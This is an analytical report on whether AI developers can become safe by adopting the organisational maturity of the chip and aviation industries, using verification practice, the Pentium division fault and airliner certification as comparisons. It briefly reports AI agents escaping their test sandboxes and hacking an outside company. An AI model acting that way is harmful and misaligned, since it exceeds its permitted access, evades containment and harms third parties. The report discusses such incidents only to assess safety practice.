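# Can ordinary organisational maturity make AI safe? Validation, safety staffing and liability in fast-growing AI companies

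## What does it mean to say that AI companies only need to mature?

Many people expect the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to get better at catching faults as they grow, as makers of computer chips and airliners did. Those manufacturers once sold products with costly or deadly faults. Over several decades they hired people to look for faults, wrote down how to look, and learned to hold a product back when the checks went badly. On this view, AI companies are young and in a hurry, and they lack roughly what chip and aircraft makers lacked early on.

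The companies in question are mainly frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They supposedly need organisational maturity. A company is mature in this sense when its safety depends on written processes, independent checks, trained staff and recorded lessons rather than on the efforts of particular individuals.

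The claim that AI companies only need to mature can mean three things, and people often shift between them. The weakest version is that mature practice is necessary, so no AI company will be safe without it. A stronger version is that mature practice is sufficient, so a developer that did everything a good chip or aircraft maker does would produce safe models. The third is a forecast that companies will adopt mature practice by themselves, because customers will refuse unreliable products, courts will award damages and insurers will charge careless firms more. Someone can accept the second version and reject the third, believing that maturity would be enough but that no AI company will reach it unless forced to.

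### Where the word "maturity" comes from

The engineering use of "maturity" grew out of government purchasing. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, began developing a way for the federal government to judge its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting scale, which has five levels.

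At the bottom level, staff improvise. Some of their products turn out well, but only through exceptional effort by particular people, and when a project falls behind, managers cut the reviews and tests first. At the second level, each project has plans and cost tracking, so a team can repeat an earlier success. At the third, the whole company follows one written process and trains its staff in it. At the fourth, companies measure the quality of their work in numbers. At the top, staff trace defects to their causes and change the process to prevent the same kind of defect from recurring.

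The model's designers did not think companies could climb its levels quickly. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues wrote in *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, a shorter account of the same scheme, that an organisation may need ten years or more. They advised against skipping levels, arguing that a process without foundations fails under stress, when people need it most. They also conceded that new technologies make results less predictable, but thought a mature company would still catch its problems earlier than an immature one.

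A high maturity level also did not certify that a product was safe. Australia's defence purchasing agency, the Defence Materiel Organisation, used the model's successor to assess its software suppliers and saw a risk that a company with an adequate rating might still handle safety badly. Its *+SAFE, V1.2* (2007) therefore added two safety areas to the assessment, covering work such as finding hazards, estimating risks and monitoring safety incidents.

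### How a developer makes, checks and releases a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The developer first adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes the training that follows. People rate the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the network to favour the good ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it. Experts also write answers for the model to learn from. LeCun objects to this last method because many questions will always be left out, and a model that seemed clever can fail on something basic when asked one of them. Testing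 the model is difficult for the same reason, since testers can ask only a sample of the possible questions.

Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so the developer has to run evaluations, which are tests of what the finished model can do (such as help someone break into a computer) or how it tends to behave (such as whether it deceives its users). Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. By the time the evaluations are run, the company's own staff are often already using the model to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Release comes later, usually through an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers. Some companies publish the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download, and they cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

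An untested chip does little harm in a laboratory, but a model with tools and a network connection can act on the world before its maker releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed-off test environments (sandboxes) meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users and the public need in real use. NASA has its engineers verify, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that a product complies with each "shall" in its requirements. If an altimeter's specification allows a certain error at each height, for example, a technician puts the altimeter in a pressure chamber and compares the readings. The same altimeter can pass every chamber test and still have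 a dial that tired pilots misread at night, which only a trial with pilots will reveal. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's shorthand from 1984, that validation is about building the right product and verification is about building the product right. Usage in industry is looser, and chip engineers often say "validation" for both.

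### Turbojets and silicon

LeCun is also the best-known advocate of the comparison with aircraft. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. TechSpot quotes him as continuing, "Turbo jets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe." In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he added that nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI. A forum post, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, quotes his broadest version of the claim: "Making AI safe is going to happen as with every new technology".

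That is close to the forecast that maturity needs no outside push, though LeCun describes a process of refinement and says little about what drives it. In the same passage, he accepts that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but says it will not wipe out humanity. TIME's editors added a note to his airliner example saying that the trial and error killed thousands of passengers. The comparison is reassuring only to readers who share his confidence that the worst AI accident will be on about that scale.

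LeCun's turbojet analogy is about a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet. He thinks the design of present language models makes them hard to control, but that they are too weak for this to matter much. He wants to replace them with systems whose objectives engineers fix in advance, so that no output can violate those objectives. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that today's developers will make today's kind of model safe by testing it more.

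When LeCun discusses current systems, he sounds critical of the companies. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with runaway agents were "totally preventable". He said that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed, and that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. It is plausible that the labs are immature in this way. But that makes it harder to believe that commercial pressure alone will fix the problem, because OpenAI already had customers and a reputation to lose when its agents got out.

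A former hardware engineer who moved into machine learning worked out the comparison with chips in more detail, in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter draws four parallels:

- The critical use comes after the design work. Fabricating a chip is expensive, so engineers put great effort into checking the design beforehand, and with AI too the danger lies in running the system once it exists.
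- Checking is "an inherent cost of creating a quality product". A typical chip team has more people testing than designing, and over decades the industry has developed randomised tests and measures of how much of a design those tests have covered.
- Outside specialists grow up around the work. Chip designers buy checking tools from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and the commenter would like METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test AI models, to fill a similar place.
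- Each generation helps to build the next. Engineers design new processors on computers that run the old ones, and developers can use today's AI to test its successor.

The parallels about timing and cost are weaker than they seem. A chip company that misses a fault pays for the wasted silicon itself, which is a large part of why it hires so many testers. An AI developer can often retrain or patch a faulty model, and strangers may bear the harm in the meantime. The commenter names reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles, as AI counterparts to chip testing, but both methods shape the product rather than check it. The parallel about outside specialists is stronger, though the commenter would only "love to see" such an industry and does not predict one.

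### The case against

In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI explicitly claimed that ordinary safety practices would be enough. If AI developers adopt the practices common in other engineering professions, he wrote, "we'll get there". He said that people who fear AI catastrophe had rejected these practices, and he called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of clever people had ever made.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to him by a physicist, now a full-time safety researcher, who worked at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Colleagues there built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. They knew exactly what a device had to do, and in what conditions. They understood how it worked well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then compared the prediction with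 a large number of test measurements, so that a mismatch would reveal something nobody had thought of. They used inspections, checklists and the study of near-misses in addition to that understanding.

The author thinks engineers cannot take even the first step with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Such an AI might, for example, found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did Amazon, but nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. Achiam had proposed hundreds of pages setting out desired behaviours and acceptable error rates. The author answers that a capable system that follows a list of prohibitions to the letter will find loopholes in it, while a system that reliably followed the spirit would need only one line, telling it not to do bad things. Nobody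 knows how to build either kind of system to the standard of a space probe.

Yet the same author calls the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation. The objection is that nobody yet knows how to carry them out for AGI. If so, a developer could have trained staff, paperwork and independent reviewers and still not know whether its product was safe.

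Readers of the essay objected. One pointed out that developers already write long specifications for their current models, and that these grow as the models improve. Another thought that robust engineering could aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks, just as vehicle engineers make a sound car without solving traffic. The author replied that a car that never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may fail immediately at speed in cold rain, and that nobody had yet made a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules. Which side is right depends on how much real use differs from the test. The readers have the stronger argument for a chatbot that answers familiar questions, but the escape of OpenAI's agents suggests that the author's worry could apply before AGI.

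Other critics accept that good practice would help a great deal but doubt that companies will adopt it unprompted. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, by a member of the Harvard faculty, gives the fullest answer to the forecast. The author grants that it is partly right, because unsafe models become less useful as models act more on their own, and people will pay for safety. But markets and institutions take time to adjust. Commercial aviation had every reason to avoid crashes, yet it took fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. The author expects that AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to the equivalent of spaceships in ten years.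 AI safety is also harder to measure, because general-purpose models have no outcome as clear as whether an aircraft landed safely.

### What would have to be true

The sufficiency claim is the one worth testing closely, since few people on any side deny that good practice is necessary. It depends on four premises:

1. **The checking methods transfer to trained models.** Methods that find faults in a circuit or a wing must also find them in a network whose behaviour nobody wrote.
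2. **Companies staff and empower the checkers.** There must be enough of them, and they must be able to stop a release that the rest of the company wants.
3. **Liability makes carelessness costly.** Where strangers bear the harm, a court has to move the cost back to the developer. It can do so under negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, or under strict liability, which applies whatever care the developer took. Either way the developer must be able to pay.
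4. **Failures stay small enough, and come slowly enough, to learn from.** Aircraft makers studied each wreck and changed the next aircraft.

The argument can sometimes survive a weak premise. For instance, a regulator with power to fine or forbid could partly replace the courts, though relying on one would concede that companies do not mature by themselves. It is harder to see what could replace the chance to learn from failures, which is the premise LeCun relies on most. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no overpowering system can appear all at once (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, chiefly because organisations are slow to take up new tools.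 The hardware engineer's parallels mainly concern whether chip companies' methods transfer to AI, not the pace of failures. Whether the methods transfer depends first on what chip companies actually do when they check a design.

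## How do chip companies check a design, and how well does it work?

Chip companies do most of their checking while the design is still computer code, because errors are cheaper to fix in code than in silicon. A divider, the circuit that divides one number by another, is a convenient example because it is small and the industry's most famous fault was in one.

### From specification to silicon

The process begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do. For a divider this can be exact, because an international standard for computer arithmetic defines the correct result of every division. Most of a chip has no such standard, so engineers describe it in ordinary prose, which two readers may understand differently. Specifications also change during the work. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon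 Success Plummets*, attributes 70% of respins, in which a chip is manufactured again to correct faults, to design errors caused by such changes.

Designers turn the specification into code that describes how the values stored in the circuit change at each tick of the chip's clock. Software later converts this code into logic gates and then into a physical layout. While the designers write the code, verification engineers write a plan that lists the features to check, a method for checking each one, and the results that will count as enough. Reddi and Tschand explain in *Week 13* of their course notes on hardware design why the verification engineers and the designers should be different people. If one person does both jobs, a misreading of the specification ends up in both the design and its tests, so the tests don't catch it.

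Testing a divider on every pair of 64-bit numbers is infeasible. There are 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and at a billion tests a second they would take about 10^22 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Most circuits are even harder to test exhaustively because they have memory, so their output also depends on what happened earlier. Reddi and Tschand imagine a simple processor with 32 registers of 32 bits each and one kilobyte of fast memory. Those parts alone hold 9,216 bits, so they can be in 2^9,216 different states.

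Engineers therefore test a sample, mostly by constrained random simulation. A program generates random inputs that obey the rules for legal use, and engineers weight these inputs towards cases they suspect will expose bugs, such as division by zero or a huge number divided by a tiny one. The program feeds each input to a simulation of the design and to a separate reference model, which computes the right answer. When the two results differ, someone has to find out why. Murphy (2025), in *AI RTL Generation versus AI RTL Verification*, reports that this debugging takes up 47% of all verification effort.

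Engineers measure coverage to judge whether the sample is good enough. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests have exercised. For functional coverage, engineers use the plan to list situations that should be tested, such as a division by zero while another device interrupts the processor, and measure the share that has occurred at least once. They then aim new tests at the gaps. Because people write the list, a team can reach 100% functional coverage and still miss a situation that nobody thought of.

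In formal proof, an engineer states a property in a mathematical language, and a tool either proves that it holds for every possible input, rather than a sample, or produces a counterexample. Reddi and Tschand give the example of a rule that every request must eventually get a response. Their formal version requires the response within 1 to 16 clock ticks, so somebody had to choose the number 16 and could have chosen wrongly. Proof works well on small, critical blocks and on limited questions, such as whether a circuit behaves properly for its first thousand ticks. Nobody can prove a whole modern processor correct, because it has too many states for the tools to handle.

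Before manufacture, teams often load the design onto reprogrammable hardware, which runs it much faster than simulation and lets them start real software. Managers then decide whether to "tape out", or send the layout to the factory, based on coverage, how quickly new bugs are still turning up, and whether the known bugs are acceptable. The decision is expensive to reverse. At the 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing, the set of masks used to print the circuit costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

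When the first chips come back from the factory, engineers run software on them at full speed and vary the voltage and temperature. They can run more tests in a few seconds than in months of simulation, but it is much harder to see inside the circuit when something goes wrong. The factory also tests every chip, but only to detect manufacturing flaws, so a chip that accurately reproduces a bad design will pass.

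### The Pentium division fault

Intel began selling the Pentium processor in 1993. Its division circuit calculated each answer in steps, using a built-in table at each one, and a few cells of the table wrongly held zero. Most divisions never used those cells, so with random inputs only about one division in nine billion came out wrong.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault while working on twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two), according to PVS-Studio's *Bug Inside* (2016). In June 1994 his results stopped agreeing with each other, and it took him until October to rule out every cause but the chip. A software company confirmed the fault and posted his email on an online forum, where ten more confirmations arrived within a day. Intel already knew about the fault but had not told the owners of affected chips. Abort Retry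 Fail's *Intel* recounts that the company told the trade press that November that it had discovered the problem in the middle of the year and corrected it in newer chips.

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would meet the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, described a situation in which it would occur about every three milliseconds. The figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about the numbers people divide, which Intel treated as random. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, reported that Tim Coe, who designed arithmetic circuits at another chip company, had worked out that the divisors that could trigger the error lay just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27. Such numbers are common in ordinary computing, because small rounding errors turn 3 into 2.9999999. In the worst case Coe found, a Pentium divided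 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.333739 instead of 1.333820. The divisor is one less than 3 × 2^20. Computers handle powers of two separately, so the chip processed it as a number just under 3.

The same arithmetic shows why random testing could miss the fault. A simulator running a thousand random divisions a second would take about 100 days, on average, to hit one wrong answer. Tests weighted towards numbers just below 3 would have found the fault much sooner, but nobody had a reason to weight them that way. Checking the table directly would also have found it.

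At first Intel replaced a chip only if its owner could persuade an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reports that CNN covered the story on 22 November, talk shows began joking about Intel, and IBM announced on 12 December that it would stop shipping computers with Pentiums. A week later Intel offered every owner a replacement, and the recall cost it $475 million.

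In the years that followed, Intel and its rival AMD began using computers to prove that their arithmetic circuits were correct. Division suits this method well because the circuit is small and the right answer is always clearly defined. Intel also designed its later processors to load corrections to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Pentium Chip Error* traces this change to the division fault. A microcode update can work around some faults after a chip is sold, but it cannot change the circuit itself.

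Neither change would have caught Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018 and that affected billions of processors. Modern processors save time by starting work on instructions whose results may not be needed. The researchers found that this early work left small differences in timing, which an attacker could use to read secret data. Reddi and Tschand point out that the hardware was doing exactly what its designers intended. It had passed verification in the strict sense that it matched its specification, but the specification did not cover this kind of leak.

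### How often the first chip works

The best-known figures on the whole process come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has run with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The latest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 participants. 320 worked on chips whose circuits are fixed at manufacture (which the survey calls IC/ASIC), and 284 worked on FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

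The IC/ASIC participants reported that verification took 49% of project time on average. Only 5% said the first version manufactured was good enough to go into production (first-silicon success), compared with 14.4% in 2024. Most projects were behind schedule. Among the FPGA participants who answered the question, 98% said at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production.

First-silicon success was mediocre but steady for years. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts it between 30% and 33% in surveys from 2010 to 2020, except for 26% in 2018. It then fell to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, a drop that a Siemens executive called "astonishing and shocking" (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*).

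The direction of the fall is easier to believe than its exact size. Siemens sells products meant to fix the problem the survey describes, and the latest figure, 5% of 320 people, represents only 16. Chance alone probably cannot explain the fall from 14.4%, but a change in who answered might. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that the survey recruited from industry mailing lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024, which brought in more people with responsibility for whole systems. If so, the 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other but not directly with earlier ones. Yet Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the 2024 sample as drawn from acquired industry lists, with the company's own customers left out to avoid bias. If that earlier description is right, the change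 in sampling may have come between 2024 and 2026, when the figure had its steepest proportional drop.

Some respins are also planned. Schirrmeister says that some large chipmakers allow for as many as four. A company that budgets for a second version may deliberately send out the first one early to learn from it. The survey would count that as a failure, even though the first version served its purpose.

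Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who runs the survey, warns against blaming the decline on any single cause, such as a shortage of engineers or pressure to finish. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he suggests that the work itself has changed. Nearly every chip now contains at least one processor, and its behaviour depends on software, power management and security features that different teams own. As a result, according to Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can fail when its blocks interact under real conditions, even if each block is correct, the coverage targets are met and the proofs are complete. Foster's explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* disputes a related explanation, that the most advanced designs are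 lowering the average, on the grounds that there are too few of them to do so.

Matt Graham of Cadence, another verification-software company, gives a simpler reason in the earlier Semiconductor Engineering article. He says some companies that used to make one chip every 18 months now make four or five a year, and nobody is hiring four times as many people. If he is right, even an industry with decades of practice checks its designs less well when it is under pressure to release products faster.

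### Who does the checking

The survey's latest published staffing figures are from 2022. Siemens' *Part 8*, part of that year's results, found about one verification engineer for every designer at a project's busiest point. On processor teams, five verification engineers per designer was not unusual. The LessWrong hardware engineer's claim that a typical chip team has more testers than designers therefore fits processor teams better than the average team. However, designers also spent 49% of their own time on verification in 2022.

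Between 2007 and 2022, the number of verification engineers on a project grew by 6.2% a year and the number of designers by 2.7%. Over the fifteen years, the number of verification engineers grew by a factor of about 2.5 and the number of designers by about 1.5. If the two groups were about equal in size by 2022, this implies that projects had roughly six verification engineers for every ten designers in 2007.

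The share of chips that worked first time stayed near 30% for a decade and then fell, despite the hiring. Without the extra engineers it would probably have been lower, because designs were becoming much harder to check, though the engineers may have achieved little. Foster (2015) provides weak evidence that they helped. In the 2014 survey, small designs had fewer verification engineers per designer than large ones and also succeeded first time less often, and he suggested that thin staffing might be one contributing factor. But small projects also differ from large ones in other ways, including how far they had adopted advanced methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much an extra engineer helps.

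Experience seems to matter as well as numbers. Carmakers, cloud-computing companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own, and Foster's 2025 article on these newcomers reports that the decline is "especially pronounced" among them. They hire excellent engineers but lack the knowledge established chip companies have built up over decades about which rare cases make a project fail and when a design is ready to send out. Many also come from software, where a company can release a product quickly and patch it later, and they tend to treat verification as overhead. Foster says they need "organizational maturity", a term he uses in much the same sense as this report. He gives no separate success rate for them and ends by recommending Siemens' tools, so this is an informed opinion more than a measurement. It fits the view of the maturity model's designers that good process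 takes many years to build and that hiring talented people is no substitute.

Chip companies now use AI for some of this checking. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond trial projects, though only 9% said it was broadly integrated into their work, according to Siemens. Reddi and Tschand worry that this could make the checks less independent. If similar language models write both the design and its tests, they may misread the specification in the same way, which is the error that separate teams are meant to prevent. The same worry applies to the LessWrong commenter's hope that today's AI can help test its successor.

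### Why companies pay for it

No general law requires a chip company to hire one verification engineer per designer. Some markets have rules, such as the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, which calls for extra safety mechanisms and deliberate fault injection. But processor makers built large verification teams for ordinary commercial products, and they had two good reasons.

First, a fault found in the laboratory is expensive for the company itself. It has to pay for new masks and wait months for new chips. Foster notes that with the most advanced manufacturing, a single such respin can wipe out a whole product cycle. The phone or car that needs the chip may also be late. A manager who cuts the verification budget may well still be in the job when the company has to pay for the fault.

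The second is that the fault is visible in the chip's output. A chip that gives a wrong quotient will give it again when the division is repeated, and anyone with another computer can confirm that it is wrong. Nicely could prove his case to strangers within days of publishing it. Intel then argued with its customers about whether the error mattered, but could not deny that it existed.

Intel's conduct in 1994 shows how much depends on these two conditions. Before the fault became public, telling owners would have cost Intel a lot and silence cost it little, so it fixed its future chips and kept quiet. It replaced the old ones only after the press and IBM had made refusing more expensive. Chip companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to check a design before manufacture than to help people who have already bought the chip, unless those people can see the fault and a customer as large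 as IBM takes their side.

The chip industry is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will build similar departments on their own. AI developers can often patch a faulty model, so they escape much of the penalty that made chip managers cautious. They will still attend to faults that annoy paying users, because those users complain and can leave, but they have much less commercial reason to look for faults that appear rarely or that help one customer harm a stranger. Even if AI companies matched the chip industry's staffing ratio, that would mean little without the reasons behind it.

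The record also counts against the stronger claim that mature practice is sufficient. Chip engineers have decades of experience, purpose-built tools and a written specification, which AI developers largely lack for a model's behaviour. Their first version still usually fails. The public is protected because engineers normally find its faults in a laboratory and the company is willing to pay for another version. For the same protection, an AI developer would have to keep a new model away from real systems, including its own, during testing, and expect to rework it more often than not. Some faults would still reach customers, as they do with chips, and the protection would depend on people being able to survive and correct those faults.

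## How did airliners become safe, and why did the system fail on the 737 MAX?

Unlike the owner of a faulty Pentium, who could send the chip back, passengers have no remedy when an aircraft's controls fail in flight. Aircraft makers therefore have to find deadly faults beforehand, and governments check whether they have. Aviation is the best-known case of a dangerous technology becoming safe through organised effort. Yet in 2017 the same system let the 737 MAX into service, and two of the planes crashed within two years.

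### How far the accident rate has fallen

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers commercial jets since 1959, soon after they entered regular service, excluding those built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. These jets made 998 million departures and had 645 fatal accidents. Only 31 of those accidents happened between 2016 and 2025, although airlines flew far more in that decade than in the early ones. The fatal accident rate for 2016 to 2025 was 60% lower than for the previous decade.

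Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prefers to measure airline safety by the chance that a boarding passenger will die on the flight. His worldwide figures, reported in MIT News' *Study*, are one in 350,000 for 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every decade.

Figures for a single year depend heavily on definitions. The airlines' trade association counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, using a definition that includes propeller aircraft (IATA, 2026), while Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) lists three. Both Airbus and Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause.

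Airbus credits much of the long-run fall in the fatal accident rate to technology. It sorts jets into four generations and gives the latest ten-year average for each. The earliest jets had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights and the second generation had 1.11. The third, with electronic displays and computerised navigation, has 0.14. The fourth, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, has 0.04. The comparison probably overstates the effect of technology, since the early jets also flew when training and air traffic control were poorer. Airbus also has an interest in the result, because its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights.

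Organisations seem to matter at least as much as equipment. Barnett divides countries into three groups by safety record. Passengers in the weakest group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the strongest, though airlines in both groups fly Boeing and Airbus jets. Older aircraft and worse airports must explain some of that gap, but the whole gap is about ten times the one between Airbus's third and fourth generations of jets.

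### What a manufacturer has to show

Before airlines can use a new aircraft model, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that the design meets the safety rules. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of its rules are simple design requirements with a safety margin. A wing, for instance, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Other rules require the manufacturer to analyse what could go wrong.

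For that analysis, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved. They call each answer a failure condition and assign it to a hazard class. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The classes below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which also has a class for failures with no effect on safety and sets no limit on how often those may occur.

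| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

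The one-in-a-billion figure is a rough calculation. The overall aim was less than one accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the overall rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

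The FAA also has a simpler rule, which predates the numbers. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. This is why aircraft have duplicate engines, hydraulic systems and sensors. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If its failure could destroy the aircraft, that is 10,000 times too often. Two such sensors would both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours, if nothing can disable both together. Engineers therefore keep duplicate systems physically and electrically apart.

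The FAA treats these calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement. It generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, because the assumptions behind it may be wrong.

### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

Testing the finished system instead of relying on the assumptions takes a long time when the acceptable failure rate is low. If a system fails at random at a constant rate of p per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs a test that a system failing at rate p would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pT) equal to 0.05 gives pT ≈ 3, so the system has to run for about 3/p hours without a failure.

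For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the test takes three billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one test rig. A thousand rigs would still need 342 years. By Boeing's count, all the jets in its statistics have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Even if every one of them had carried an identical system that never failed, those hours would be too few to demonstrate the target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether there was a way around this for software. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at this rate, a single unit would need over a million years of testing, on average, to produce one failure. They then considered two apparent shortcuts.

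One shortcut is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so it takes longer to find. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

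The other shortcut is to copy what works for hardware. Separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and the system handles one input a second. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

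Separately written versions of a program can realistically fail together, because different programmers find the same things difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli showed that a team could badly underestimate this risk without noticing. Versions that failed together a thousand times more often than the team assumed could still run for a century, probably without ever failing together.

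Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. They argued that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing can give only about even odds that it will run for that long again. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence about the next thousand years. To be more confident, that person would need to know something about how the system works or how its makers built it.

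### What aviation does about software

Aviation regulators therefore accept DO-178C, an industry guideline, instead of asking for a measured failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, how thoroughly a company must check its code depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. The guideline offers no method for predicting reliability from data such as the rate at which testers find bugs, because its drafters did not trust the results.

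Each level has a list of objectives, such as documenting the requirements, tracing each one to the code that implements it, and measuring code coverage. For the previous edition, Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* counts 28 objectives at level D, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. Level A has only one more objective than level B, and much of its extra rigour comes from independence, the same separation of checker and author that chip teams aim for. In the current edition, level A requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, while level B requires it for 18.

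Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision affects the outcome. For example, software might be designed to act only when the aircraft's nose is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. These conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the software must act. In each of the others, a different condition is false and the software must do nothing. These tests would reveal that a programmer had forgotten to check the flaps, but not that the sensor reporting a high nose was broken and that the designers had given the software no way to detect this.

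John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, points out that engineers analyse safety until they have written the requirements for each system, and then check only that the software meets them. So DO-178C is mostly verification, and it depends on someone having already validated the requirements.

Rushby has also questioned how much the process proves. In *Scientific Certification*, he summed up its logic as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He saw little evidence about which practices work, or that doing more of them helps. But his *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) considers evidence that the approach is effective and discusses possible reasons. If even specialists have to look for the reasons, a company in another industry could adopt the whole process and still miss whatever makes it work in aviation.

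### Learning from crashes and near misses

Some faults will always get through certification, so aviation also depends on learning from failures in service. Under the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it, to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of both the FAA and the industry, so it can criticise either, and it publishes its findings in full.

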